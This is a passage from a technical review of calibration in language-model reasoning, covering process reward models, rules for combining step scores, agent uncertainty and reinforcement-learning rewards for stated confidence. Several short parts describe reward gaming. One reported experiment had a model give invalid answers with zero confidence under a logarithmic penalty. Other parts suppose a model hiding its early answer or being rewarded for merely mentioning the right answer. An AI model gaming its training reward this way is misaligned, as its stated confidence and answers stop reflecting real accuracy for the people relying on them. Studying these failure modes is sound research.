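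Zhang and colleagues also compared how well verifiers trained on each kind of label find the first wrong step in a solution. Their measure, F1, combines accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one. The verifier trained on 264,000 human-labeled examples had an average F1 of 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the one trained on labels from a language-model judge and 40.1 for the one trained on 860,000 examples with Monte Carlo labels. When the same verifiers chose the best of eight solutions, the ranking reversed, and none of them beat a majority vote. A verifier can therefore be fairly good at picking answers without being good at judging steps.

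They also noticed that many existing process reward models give their lowest score to the step that states the final answer. These models seem to have drifted towards scoring the whole solution at that step. If the last score already covers the earlier steps, multiplying it by their scores counts some of the risk of error twice.

### From products to averages

The standard early method, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A process reward model estimates these probabilities after training on human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 solutions gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote and 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final answers.

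The annotators stopped at the first mistake in each solution, so every label describes a step that follows only correct steps. The model therefore learns the conditional probabilities needed for the product rule. Its scores may still underestimate the probability that a step is correct, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose many solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers, which probably made errors more common in the training data than in ordinary solutions. This matters little for choosing the best solution, which was their aim.

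*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* also tested using the lowest step score instead of the product, and reports that the two rules performed about equally well. That is plausible for ranking, since one very low score pulls down both. But the two rules can give very different estimates of accuracy. For twenty steps scored at 0.97 each, the product is 0.54 and the minimum is 0.97.

The minimum would be correct if the steps always stood or fell together, for instance because they all relied on one doubtful reading of the question. In general, if $p_i$ is the overall chance that step $i$ is right, without assuming anything about the other steps, then

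$$\max\Bigl(0,\ 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i .$$

If each of twenty steps has a 0.97 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.97. Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole chain gives the most optimistic value consistent with the step scores.

The two rules can also rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has twenty steps scored at 0.97 each, and another has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.90. The longer solution scores higher under the minimum (0.97 against 0.90) but lower under the product (0.54 against 0.86).

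Some later work kept the product, including *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), but many recent systems use an average instead. *PRISM* (2026) gives full credit for a correct step and half credit for a neutral one, then divides the total by the number of steps. Half credit is meant to reduce the penalty on long traces, where neutral steps are common. The final score depends mostly on a separate check of the answer. Solutions that fail this check score below 0.3, and those that pass score at least 0.5. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses a geometric mean, which a single bad step lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Like the geometric mean of token probabilities, it doesn't fall as equally risky steps are added.

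An average can hide an error that ruins the answer. If nineteen steps score 0.97 and one scores 0.05, the product is 0.03, the geometric mean is 0.84 and the ordinary mean is 0.92. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) describes this effect in a ranking of language models. With averaged step scores, the weakest model kept about 77% of the top model's score, but on a stricter measure that penalises the first error, the drop was about 52%. The paper attributes the difference to partial credit for valid steps in flawed chains.

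Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use a softened version of the minimum for training. Their verifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that an error has occurred anywhere up to step $t$, and combines the estimates as

$$\sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}} .$$

A small $\alpha$ gives nearly all the weight to the step with the highest error probability, and a large one gives an ordinary average. The verifier needs only final answers as labels, because training adjusts the step estimates until the combined figure predicts whether the answer is right. When Jia and colleagues tried the plain maximum, the verifier soon gave meaningful estimates only at the last step. This is understandable, since the last estimate covers every earlier error and is enough to predict the result. The last estimate is also the only one that gives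 the chance of an error in the complete solution, so combining it with the earlier ones improves the training rather than the final confidence.

### Small errors in long chains

Multiplying is the right way to combine correctness scores, but it magnifies any consistent bias in them, such as when a verifier gives each step 0.99 and the true figure is 0.97.

| Steps | Reported chance that all are right | True chance | Gap (points) | Reported ÷ true |
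|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 39 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 32 | 7.7 |

An error of two points per step becomes 27 points over twenty steps. The gap eventually shrinks because both figures approach zero, but the ratio between them keeps growing.

Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. If the verifier gave 0.99 to ten of the twenty steps and 0.95 to the other ten, and each step's true probability of being correct was 0.97, the product would still be 0.54. Expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.02 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the error. A low step-level ECE is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't determine how accurate the product will be.

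In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor, in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, reported some of the lowest step-level calibration errors so far. They fitted a 26-billion-parameter language model with an output layer that returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question, then asked it whether each step of a solution was correct. On 16,548 steps with human labels, its ECE was 0.073. Adjusting the probabilities using 100 labelled solutions lowered the ECE to 0.011.

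That figure is mostly due to the adjustment. With the same 100 labels, the ECE of an ordinary language-model judge fell from 0.211 to 0.015, and a specialised process reward model from Zhang and colleagues reached 0.012. The better evidence for the paper's own model is its AUROC of 0.972 for separating right steps from wrong ones, compared with 0.954 for the process reward model and 0.940 for the judge.

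Even an ECE of 0.011 can lead to a large error in long chains. If the verifier's errors were all overconfidence, it would give 0.981 to steps that are right 97% of the time, and the product over twenty steps would be 0.68 instead of 0.54. The test provides little evidence about chains of that length, because it has only about five labelled steps per solution, and Agnihotri and Kapoor did not report the calibration of the product.

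They tried avoiding multiplication by showing the model the whole solution and asking which step contains the first error, with "none" as an option. The probability of "none" is the model's estimate of the chance that the solution has no errors, so a researcher could calibrate it against complete solutions of each length. On 4,451 answers by a small model to hard problems, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.781.

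To check whether the flagged steps were real errors, Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed answers and had the small model restart four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. The model succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted before the step and 6.9% when it restarted after it. There was no such drop around a randomly chosen step.

The model's calibration on mixed problems didn't carry over to hard ones. When it judged final answers to hard problems, it gave them a mean probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. On a broader set of problems, it had been slightly underconfident. Its two calibration parameters were fitted on answers of mixed difficulty, and Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting them on about a hundred answers to hard problems. Problems that need long solutions may also require refitting, since a verifier calibrated on short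 solutions could be biased on every step of a long one.

### Overstated chances of success

Verifiers that predict eventual success avoid the need to multiply step scores, but they can overestimate it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had language models complete partial solutions many times and compared the share of right answers with the scores from published process reward models. The scores tended to be too high, especially for weaker language models and for problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

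Part of this overstatement may come from reading the scores as predictions the verifiers were not trained to make. One verifier, from Alibaba's Qwen team, was trained on labels that mark where the first error occurs. It could give the first step of the twenty-step problem 0.97, which would be perfectly calibrated for that step, while the chance of finishing correctly was 0.54. Park and colleagues would count this as an overestimate of 43 points, and it is one when the score is used to forecast whether the solution will finish correctly, as several methods do.

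Another cause is that the chance of success depends on which model continues the solution, and the verifier has no information about that. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. If $r$ is the score, $q_1$ is the success rate of the model that produced the training labels, and $q_2$ is the success rate of the model now solving the problem, then

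$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

The first difference is the verifier's own error, and the second comes from the change of model. Suppose the labelling model succeeds 80% of the time from some point and a weaker model succeeds 50% of the time. A verifier that had learned its labels perfectly would overstate the weaker model's chances by 30 percentage points. Qiao and colleagues found this kind of bias when they tested a verifier on a language model with 2 billion parameters. The bias was larger on a type of problem the verifier had not seen in training.

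Park and colleagues correct the bias by retraining the verifier's output layer on completions from the model that will actually solve the problems. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate instead of one value. For quantile $\beta$, a prediction $r$ when the observed rate is $p$ costs

$$\beta\,\max(0,\,p-r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\,r-p).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an estimate that is 10 points too high nine times as much as one that is 10 points too low. The layer therefore learns a conservative estimate, which the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time.

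Cautious scores are useful when they determine how many solutions to sample. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, a model that succeeds half the time needs 7 attempts, while one that succeeds 10% of the time needs 44. If the verifier estimates a 50% chance of success but the true chance is 10%, seven attempts give only a 52% chance of a correct solution. Park and colleagues report that the corrected scores have small calibration errors and that using them to choose the number of attempts saves computation without losing accuracy.

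*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaced quantile regression with a method that keeps the quantiles in order, so the 10% quantile can't exceed the 50% quantile. Calibration improved substantially for verifiers that already ranked partial solutions reliably. This makes sense because recalibration changes the scale of the scores but can't add much information that the verifier lacks.

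Another approach has the verifier report how far to trust its own score. In May 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues, in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, noted that Monte Carlo labels are noisy. With sixteen completions and a true success rate of 50%, a count of six or ten successes would be unremarkable. Their verifier, BetaPRM, therefore learns to predict a distribution over success rates, with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. The standard deviation is

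$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}} .$$

A score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.18 when $\kappa$ is 4 and of 0.04 when $\kappa$ is 99. Using this extra information to choose among sixteen solutions improved accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points, on average, over an ordinary process reward model. The system could also stop sampling early when the leading solution was reliably ahead, which reduced token use by up to a third.

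The standard deviation is useful for deciding whether to gather more evidence, but it doesn't lower confidence in an answer. If $\mu$ is calibrated, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success whether $\kappa$ is 4 or 99. To rank complete solutions, Li, Huang and colleagues average the step scores and subtract a penalty for uncertain steps, so the result isn't the probability that the solution is right.

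BetaPRM accounts for the verifier's own error but not for the change of model. Qiao and colleagues try to handle both with a group of verifiers. They give more weight to members that should be reliable on the current problem, then shift weight towards members with lower scores. This works only when the members disagree. If one member gives a score of 0.8 and another gives 0.5, the combined score moves towards 0.5. If all of them give 0.8, the result is 0.8, even if the weaker model succeeds half as often. Park and colleagues estimate the weaker model's success rate from its own completions.

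### Judging a claim only on sound premises

A step can follow logically from an earlier mistake, so a verifier that reads the whole chain may accept it. This can happen when a trace builds for seventeen steps on an error in the third step. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method designed to prevent this. ARES judges each claim using only the earlier claims it has provisionally accepted.

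One of their examples starts from the equation $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$. The trace miscopies it as $x/(3x-7) = 3/5$, then derives $5x = 9x - 20$, where the right side should be $9x - 21$, and concludes that $x = 5$. The last step follows correctly from the one before it, but the answer to the original problem is 14.

ARES needs an entailment model, which takes a set of premises and a claim and returns the probability that the claim follows. Suppose it returns these invented values.

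| Claim | If the previous claim is accepted | If it is not | ARES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/(3x-7) = 3/5$ | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| $5x = 9x - 20$ | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| $x = 5$ | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The method starts with the given equation and estimates a probability of 0.10 that the miscopied one follows from it. It adds the miscopied equation to the premises with that probability and otherwise discards it. It then judges the second claim from the remaining premises, keeps or discards it in the same way, and moves on to the third. Each claim's score is its average probability over many such runs. For the second claim, this is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or about 0.03. For the third, it is 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.05. A judge that assumed every earlier claim was true would have given the third claim 0.98.

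These scores already include compounding risk. If each of twenty claims follows from the previous one with probability 0.97, and can't be established without it, the scores are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91 and so on, down to 0.54 for the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on just two of the earlier claims, its score reflects only the risk in those two. This is an advantage over multiplying the scores of all the steps in a trace, some of which the answer may not need.

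You et al. prove how many runs of ARES are enough for a given accuracy. For a twenty-step chain, 335 runs bring all the scores within 0.1 of their exact values with 95% probability. The guarantee covers only sampling error, not errors in the entailment model's own probabilities. A bias in those probabilities would compound along the chain, just as it does in a product.

On very long artificial chains, ARES detected errors with an F1 of 90.3%, which was 27.6 points better than the next best method. Results on traces from language models were mixed. On the PRMBench benchmark, ARES had an F1 of 64.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, while asking the same model to judge the whole chain gave 64.3%. With the small Qwen3-4B, ARES had 63.6% and judging the whole chain gave 67.5%. The large gain on artificial chains supports the idea that ignoring unsound premises helps when errors spread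 through many steps. The other results suggest that the quality of the individual judgements often matters more. The ARES evaluation measured how well a threshold on the scores finds errors, so it is still unknown whether claims with a score of 0.54 are sound 54% of the time.

### Agents and their actions

An agent's steps are actions, such as searches or commands, and it is often unclear what would make one correct. For example, a search that finds nothing can still be reasonable. Researchers have therefore tended to measure the agent's uncertainty at each step and combine the measurements, often without claiming that the result is a probability.

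Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of an agent's $n$ steps as a weighted root mean square:

$$\text{run uncertainty} = \sqrt{\frac{(w_1u_1)^2 + \dots + (w_nu_n)^2}{n}} .$$

A step's weight $w_i$ is larger when the agent seems to have strayed from the question or when its observations fit its action poorly. Squaring gives very uncertain steps extra influence. On three sets of questions, SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over methods that mostly use the final step. But SAUP still averages over the steps, so if all the weights are 1 and every step has an uncertainty of 0.2, the result is 0.2 whether there are five steps or fifty.

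*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) accounts more explicitly for the uncertainty a step inherits from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent looking for the capital of an author's home country is equally likely to settle on Achebe or Yeats. If it chooses Achebe, it is certain the capital is Abuja, and if it chooses Yeats, it is certain the capital is Dublin. The last step adds no uncertainty, but the agent is still equally likely to give either answer because of the earlier choice. UProp estimates the inherited uncertainty by sampling alternative decisions at each step and measuring how much they differ from the one the agent made.

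This is the right idea for compounding errors, but UProp then corrects for the length of the run. If $I_t$ is a step's own uncertainty and $E_t$ is what it inherits, the score for a run is

$$\frac{\sum_t (I_t + E_t)}{\sum_t (1 + E_t/I_t)} .$$

Since $I_t + E_t = I_t(1 + E_t/I_t)$, this is a weighted average of the steps' own uncertainties, in which steps that inherit more count for more. If every step's own uncertainty is 0.3, the score is 0.3, no matter how many steps there are or how much they inherit. Duan and colleagues made the correction so that runs of different lengths would be comparable, and UProp improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over the best alternatives. But the correction also makes the score unsuitable for telling whether longer runs deserve less confidence.

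Scoring each step can work much better than scoring a whole run, depending on the task. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared the two methods for a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter Llama model, using the worst step's score to represent the run. On CoQA, a set of conversations in which later questions depend on earlier answers, a trained scorer had an AUROC of 0.952 when it scored each answer and 0.689 when it scored the whole conversation. On grade-school mathematics problems, the advantage was smaller (0.907 against 0.843), and some scorers did better when they judged whole solutions. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, had an AUROC of 0.880 on whole solutions and 0.670 on individual steps.

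The CoQA results also show how far the minimum and the product can be from the actual success rate. The agent answered 81.2% of individual questions correctly, but got only 16.1% of whole conversations right, with an average of 13.5 questions per conversation. If every answer had a score of 0.812, the minimum would be 0.81 and the product over 13.5 answers would be about 0.06. The product is closer but too low, probably because errors cluster in difficult conversations and some conversations are short.

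In mathematics, scoring a chain by its worst step can also underestimate the chance that its answer is right. Mavi and colleagues found that the agent reached the right answer in 60 of 879 cases despite a flawed step. In one, it invented the ages of two people, but the question needed only the sum of the ages. Whether to lower confidence in such a case depends on whether the user cares about the answer or the reasoning.

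Choosing which steps to use is even harder on long research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on questions that take many web searches to answer. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The confidence stated at the end of a run separated right answers from wrong ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

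Combining the steps' scores hardly helped. Taking the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure from 0.60 to 0.62, and at the end no combination beat the final confidence alone. Li, Yu and colleagues propose that this is because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 86.8% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. Before the last switch, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the final answer was right. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

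In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence over seven steps was 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and it found the right person, Francis L. Bartels. The product of these figures is 11%, but the first three come from failed searches that the answer doesn't depend on. A product should include only the steps that the answer depends on, and in a long run those may not be known until the end.

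Agents may still be able to forecast failure despite the low halfway figures. An agent that reports 55% may be rating its current line of search, while a forecast would also account for what the agent could try next. Asking at each step for the chance that the whole task will succeed might give a better early signal. For now, Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway through.

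## Training models to give confidence that matches their accuracy

Besides using a separate verifier to check a model's reasoning, developers can train the model itself to state accurate confidence by basing its reward on both its answer and its stated confidence.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If its answer is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$, no matter what confidence it states. On a twenty-step problem that it has a 36% chance of solving, the model gets the same expected reward whether it states 99% or 36% confidence. This scheme also rewards guessing over answering "I don't know", because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

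Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to this reward and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If $q$ is the stated confidence, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2 .$$

A right answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

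Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. This maximum is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

A model loses reward under this rule when it misjudges depth. If it states 97% confidence on every problem, it loses 0.04 on a five-step problem it solves 77% of the time, and 0.37 on a twenty-step problem it solves 36% of the time. The penalty can only affect training if the data includes deep problems.

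The reward may also give a model less incentive to improve on problems it mostly fails, which are likely to include the deepest ones. For a calibrated model, raising accuracy on a problem from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the usual reward. Raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18.

The Brier penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Some other proper scoring rules can't replace it. The logarithmic penalty, $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, has no upper limit. With this penalty, a calibrated model with a 20% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.30, but it could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Answering wrongly on purpose gives a higher average reward until the chance of being right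 reaches about 65%.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. A model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic penalty, it nearly always gave the invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The failure did not occur on real questions, where the logarithmic version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

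### Results with the calibrated reward

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset in which each question depends on two passages. They removed one passage from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack evidence. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

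| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

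Accuracy barely changed on the kind of question used in training, while calibration improved greatly. The model that was rewarded only for right answers reported close to 100% confidence on nearly every HotpotQA question, so its confidence could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The new reward accounts for most of the improvement. The RLCR model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis raised the RLCR model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's.

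Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar datasets. When the RLCR model gave incompatible answers to the same question in different samples, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. The method also helped the newer Qwen3-8B less, lowering its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (April 2026) used the same reward in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, writing it as $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. On five sets of factual questions, three of them multi-hop, training reduced ECE from 0.357 to 0.036 and raised accuracy from 24.5% to 27.4%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

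These are large improvements, but low accuracy makes them easier to achieve. A model that stated 27% confidence on every question would have no overconfident errors by this definition, and its ECE would be close to zero. But Guo, Gu and colleagues report that confidence in right and wrong answers also moved further apart, so the model did more than lower its confidence on every question.

They trained another model to signal doubt during its reasoning by writing a marker that means "uncertain". A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and $7p - 2$ without it. The marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when $p$ is below 4/7, about 57%.

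This reward could in principle train a model to account for compounding errors. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes should use the marker on any problem with nineteen or more steps, even if no single step looks doubtful. However, the prompt's instruction to use the marker when uncertain about a fact encourages the model to judge each step separately.

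Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain probably comes from formatting, since the share of responses with a proper final answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

### Habitual confidence values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this limits such training, because models start with a strong tendency to state a few high values. In a test of Qwen3-8B and two other models on mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%.

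Their argument treats the choice of a confidence value as a choice among options. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value has expected reward $u_i$, training pushes its score up or down in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the values. A value that the model rarely states gets only a weak push, even if it would earn far more than the others.

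Suppose a model has a 36% chance of solving a problem, and states 95% confidence in 98% of its attempts and 35% in the rest. Training's push towards 35% is then about 0.007. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.087, about thirteen times as strong. With eight attempts at a problem, as in their training runs, there is an 85% chance that the model never states 35%.

Their results for Qwen3-8B after RLCR training, which rewards accurate confidence, are some of the most relevant to the question of depth. The model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower, about a quarter of the drop needed to match. Together with the reported ECEs, these figures imply that the model was about 22 points overconfident on MinervaMath and about 7 points underconfident on MATH-500.

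To broaden the range of values before reinforcement learning, Wang, Luo and colleagues add a stage of fine-tuning called CalibSFT. They sample 50 attempts at each question and give every attempt a target confidence,

$$\text{target} = \tfrac12\,(\text{success rate on the question}) + \tfrac12\,y .$$

If the model solves a question in 30% of its attempts, the right attempts get a target confidence of 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.15, so the average target across all attempts is 0.30. The training set then includes equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. The model learns confidence from all these examples but learns reasoning only from those with right answers, so it isn't trained to repeat mistakes.

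Balancing the examples makes low confidence much more common in the training data than it should be. After this stage alone, the model was right on 94.6% of GSM8K problems but was severely underconfident, with an ECE of 0.306. Reinforcement learning then reduced its ECE to 0.028.

Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered the average expected calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of general questions. Average calibration also improved with the four other training methods tested.

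The correlation between the model's accuracy and mean confidence across the mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Confidence therefore followed difficulty more consistently, but it may not have fallen far enough on the harder benchmarks, because the correlation would be 1 even if confidence fell by exactly one point for every four-point drop in accuracy.

### Learning confidence from labels alone

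Fine-tuning on confidence labels can also work without reinforcement learning. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the label. They describe the labels as based on self-consistency, but the labels measure accuracy rather than agreement among samples. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, their agreement is 100% and the label is 0%. Training on these labels can therefore lower a model's confidence in errors that measuring agreement would miss, but making the labels requires knowing the correct answers.

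They trained Llama-3.2-3B on a small part of GSM8K, with a target for the confidence figure but none for the reasoning. ECE on GSM8K's test questions fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. The model also checked its work in 20% of its responses, up from less than 1.5% before training, and wrote more when its confidence was low.

The link between low confidence and longer traces is useful because uncertain answers get more checking. But if low confidence causes the model to write more, a correlation between long traces and low confidence does not show that the extra steps lower its confidence.

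A label that describes the whole question is the same for right and wrong attempts, so it also doesn't teach the model to lower its confidence when a particular trace goes wrong. This may be why Jang and colleagues found similar calibration whether they asked for confidence before or after the reasoning. They interpret the result as a sign that the model relies on an internal sense of uncertainty.

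### Confidence before and after thinking

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate its confidence twice. Before starting, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and after finishing, it estimates how likely its particular answer is to be correct. Each estimate has a separate training target.

The target for confidence before thinking is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed. The target for confidence after thinking is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 16 attempts, the first target is 0.375 for every attempt, while the second is 1 for the six successful attempts and 0 for the other ten. The training penalises the squared difference between each confidence and its target, and also rewards correct answers.

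The number of reasoning steps a problem requires should show most clearly in the model's confidence before it starts thinking, when it has only the problem to go on. After thinking, a model that can check its work may rightly be almost certain whether its answer to a twenty-step problem is correct, so a single confidence figure given at that point may reveal little about how many steps the problem required.

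Finlay and colleagues argue that using the wrong target creates a mismatch, but the effect depends on which confidence is being trained. If confidence before thinking were trained on the result of a single attempt, the target would be noisier, but the ideal value would stay the same because those results average out to the success rate. Training confidence after thinking on a shared success rate would be worse, since it rewards the model for stating the same confidence on right and wrong attempts at a problem.

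Training confidence before thinking was difficult. The training algorithm compares rewards among attempts at the same problem, so if the model states the same confidence in every attempt, every attempt receives the same reward for it and the model gets no signal to change. In early runs, confidence before thinking narrowed to a few values. The researchers therefore first trained only this confidence, for 400 of the 500 training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

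On mathematics problems like those in training, CALIBER gave the smaller model an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for the researchers' version of RLCR and 0.211 for a reward based only on correct answers. Accuracy was 78.0%, 78.6% and 78.9%, respectively. The ECEs may be slightly too low for all the methods, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which stage of each training run to report.

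CALIBER also improved on RLCR outside mathematics, although large errors remained. On SimpleQA, the smaller model was right only 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.296. Swapping the two targets made calibration worse for both model sizes on all three question sets outside the training domain.

All of these scores use the confidence stated after thinking, so they don't measure how well CALIBER trains the earlier forecast, where depth should matter most. One comparison method, which asks for confidence only before thinking, gives reason for caution. With the larger model, it had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, so it barely distinguished the problems the model would solve from those it would fail. Stating the model's overall accuracy, about 83%, on every problem would produce nearly the same scores. CALIBER's extra stage is meant to prevent this, but confirming that it does would require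 scores for the earlier forecast.

### Shaping confidence along the trace

Other methods are designed to change how confidence develops while the model reasons. Progressive confidence shaping, from May 2026, penalises the model for committing to an answer early, because an early guess can influence the text that the model later treats as evidence for that guess.

A penalty on early confidence can also make a model understate what it knows. Suppose a model gives a trial answer early in its trace, and its reward combines the Brier penalty with an extra charge of $0.2q$ for early confidence. If the trial answer is right with probability $p$, the part of the expected reward that depends on $q$ is

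$$-(q-p)^2 - 0.2\,q ,$$

which peaks at $q = p - 0.1$. The model does best by stating 10 points too little, even on an easy problem where it rightly knows the answer at once. Using the Brier penalty alone on each trial answer would avoid this, since it discourages early confidence only when that confidence exceeds accuracy.

A penalty based on token probabilities could have a different side effect. The model might settle on an answer early but avoid writing anything that reveals it until the end. Its measured confidence would then rise late, as intended, even though it considered alternatives no more than before.

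Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, reward progress towards the correct answer, which the training system knows. After each reasoning step, the system computes the probability that the model would give the correct answer $Y$ if it had to answer immediately. The gain from step $k$ is

$$C_k = \ln P(Y \mid \text{question, steps } 1 \text{ to } k) - \ln P(Y \mid \text{question, steps } 1 \text{ to } k-1).$$

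One version of PACR rewards the share of steps with a positive gain, and another rewards each step according to the size of its gain. Both keep the usual reward for a correct final answer.

The researchers first checked whether such gains accompany good reasoning. Traces with right answers had a larger share of positive steps than traces with wrong ones. Among traces with right answers, those that GPT-5 judged coherent had a larger share than those it judged flawed. Some gains were very large. In a problem about a cubic equation, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's roots to its coefficients, had a gain of 4.83, meaning that it made the correct answer about 125 times as probable.

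Yoon, Yoon and colleagues also prove that the expected gain is never negative, but only for steps that the model generates after being given the correct answer. In ordinary reasoning the model doesn't have the answer, and if its probabilities are coherent, as the proof assumes, the same algebra shows that the expected gain is zero or negative. Real models can still make progress because their immediate answers don't reflect everything they could work out. The observed gains therefore support the method better than the proof does.

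PACR's reward for steady gains in the probability of the right answer could discourage useful detours, such as considering Pericles before settling on Cleisthenes, because they temporarily lower that probability. PACR could also reward a step merely for mentioning the right answer, since a mention makes the answer's tokens more probable. Either effect could make reasoning traces more one-sided and the resulting confidence less trustworthy.

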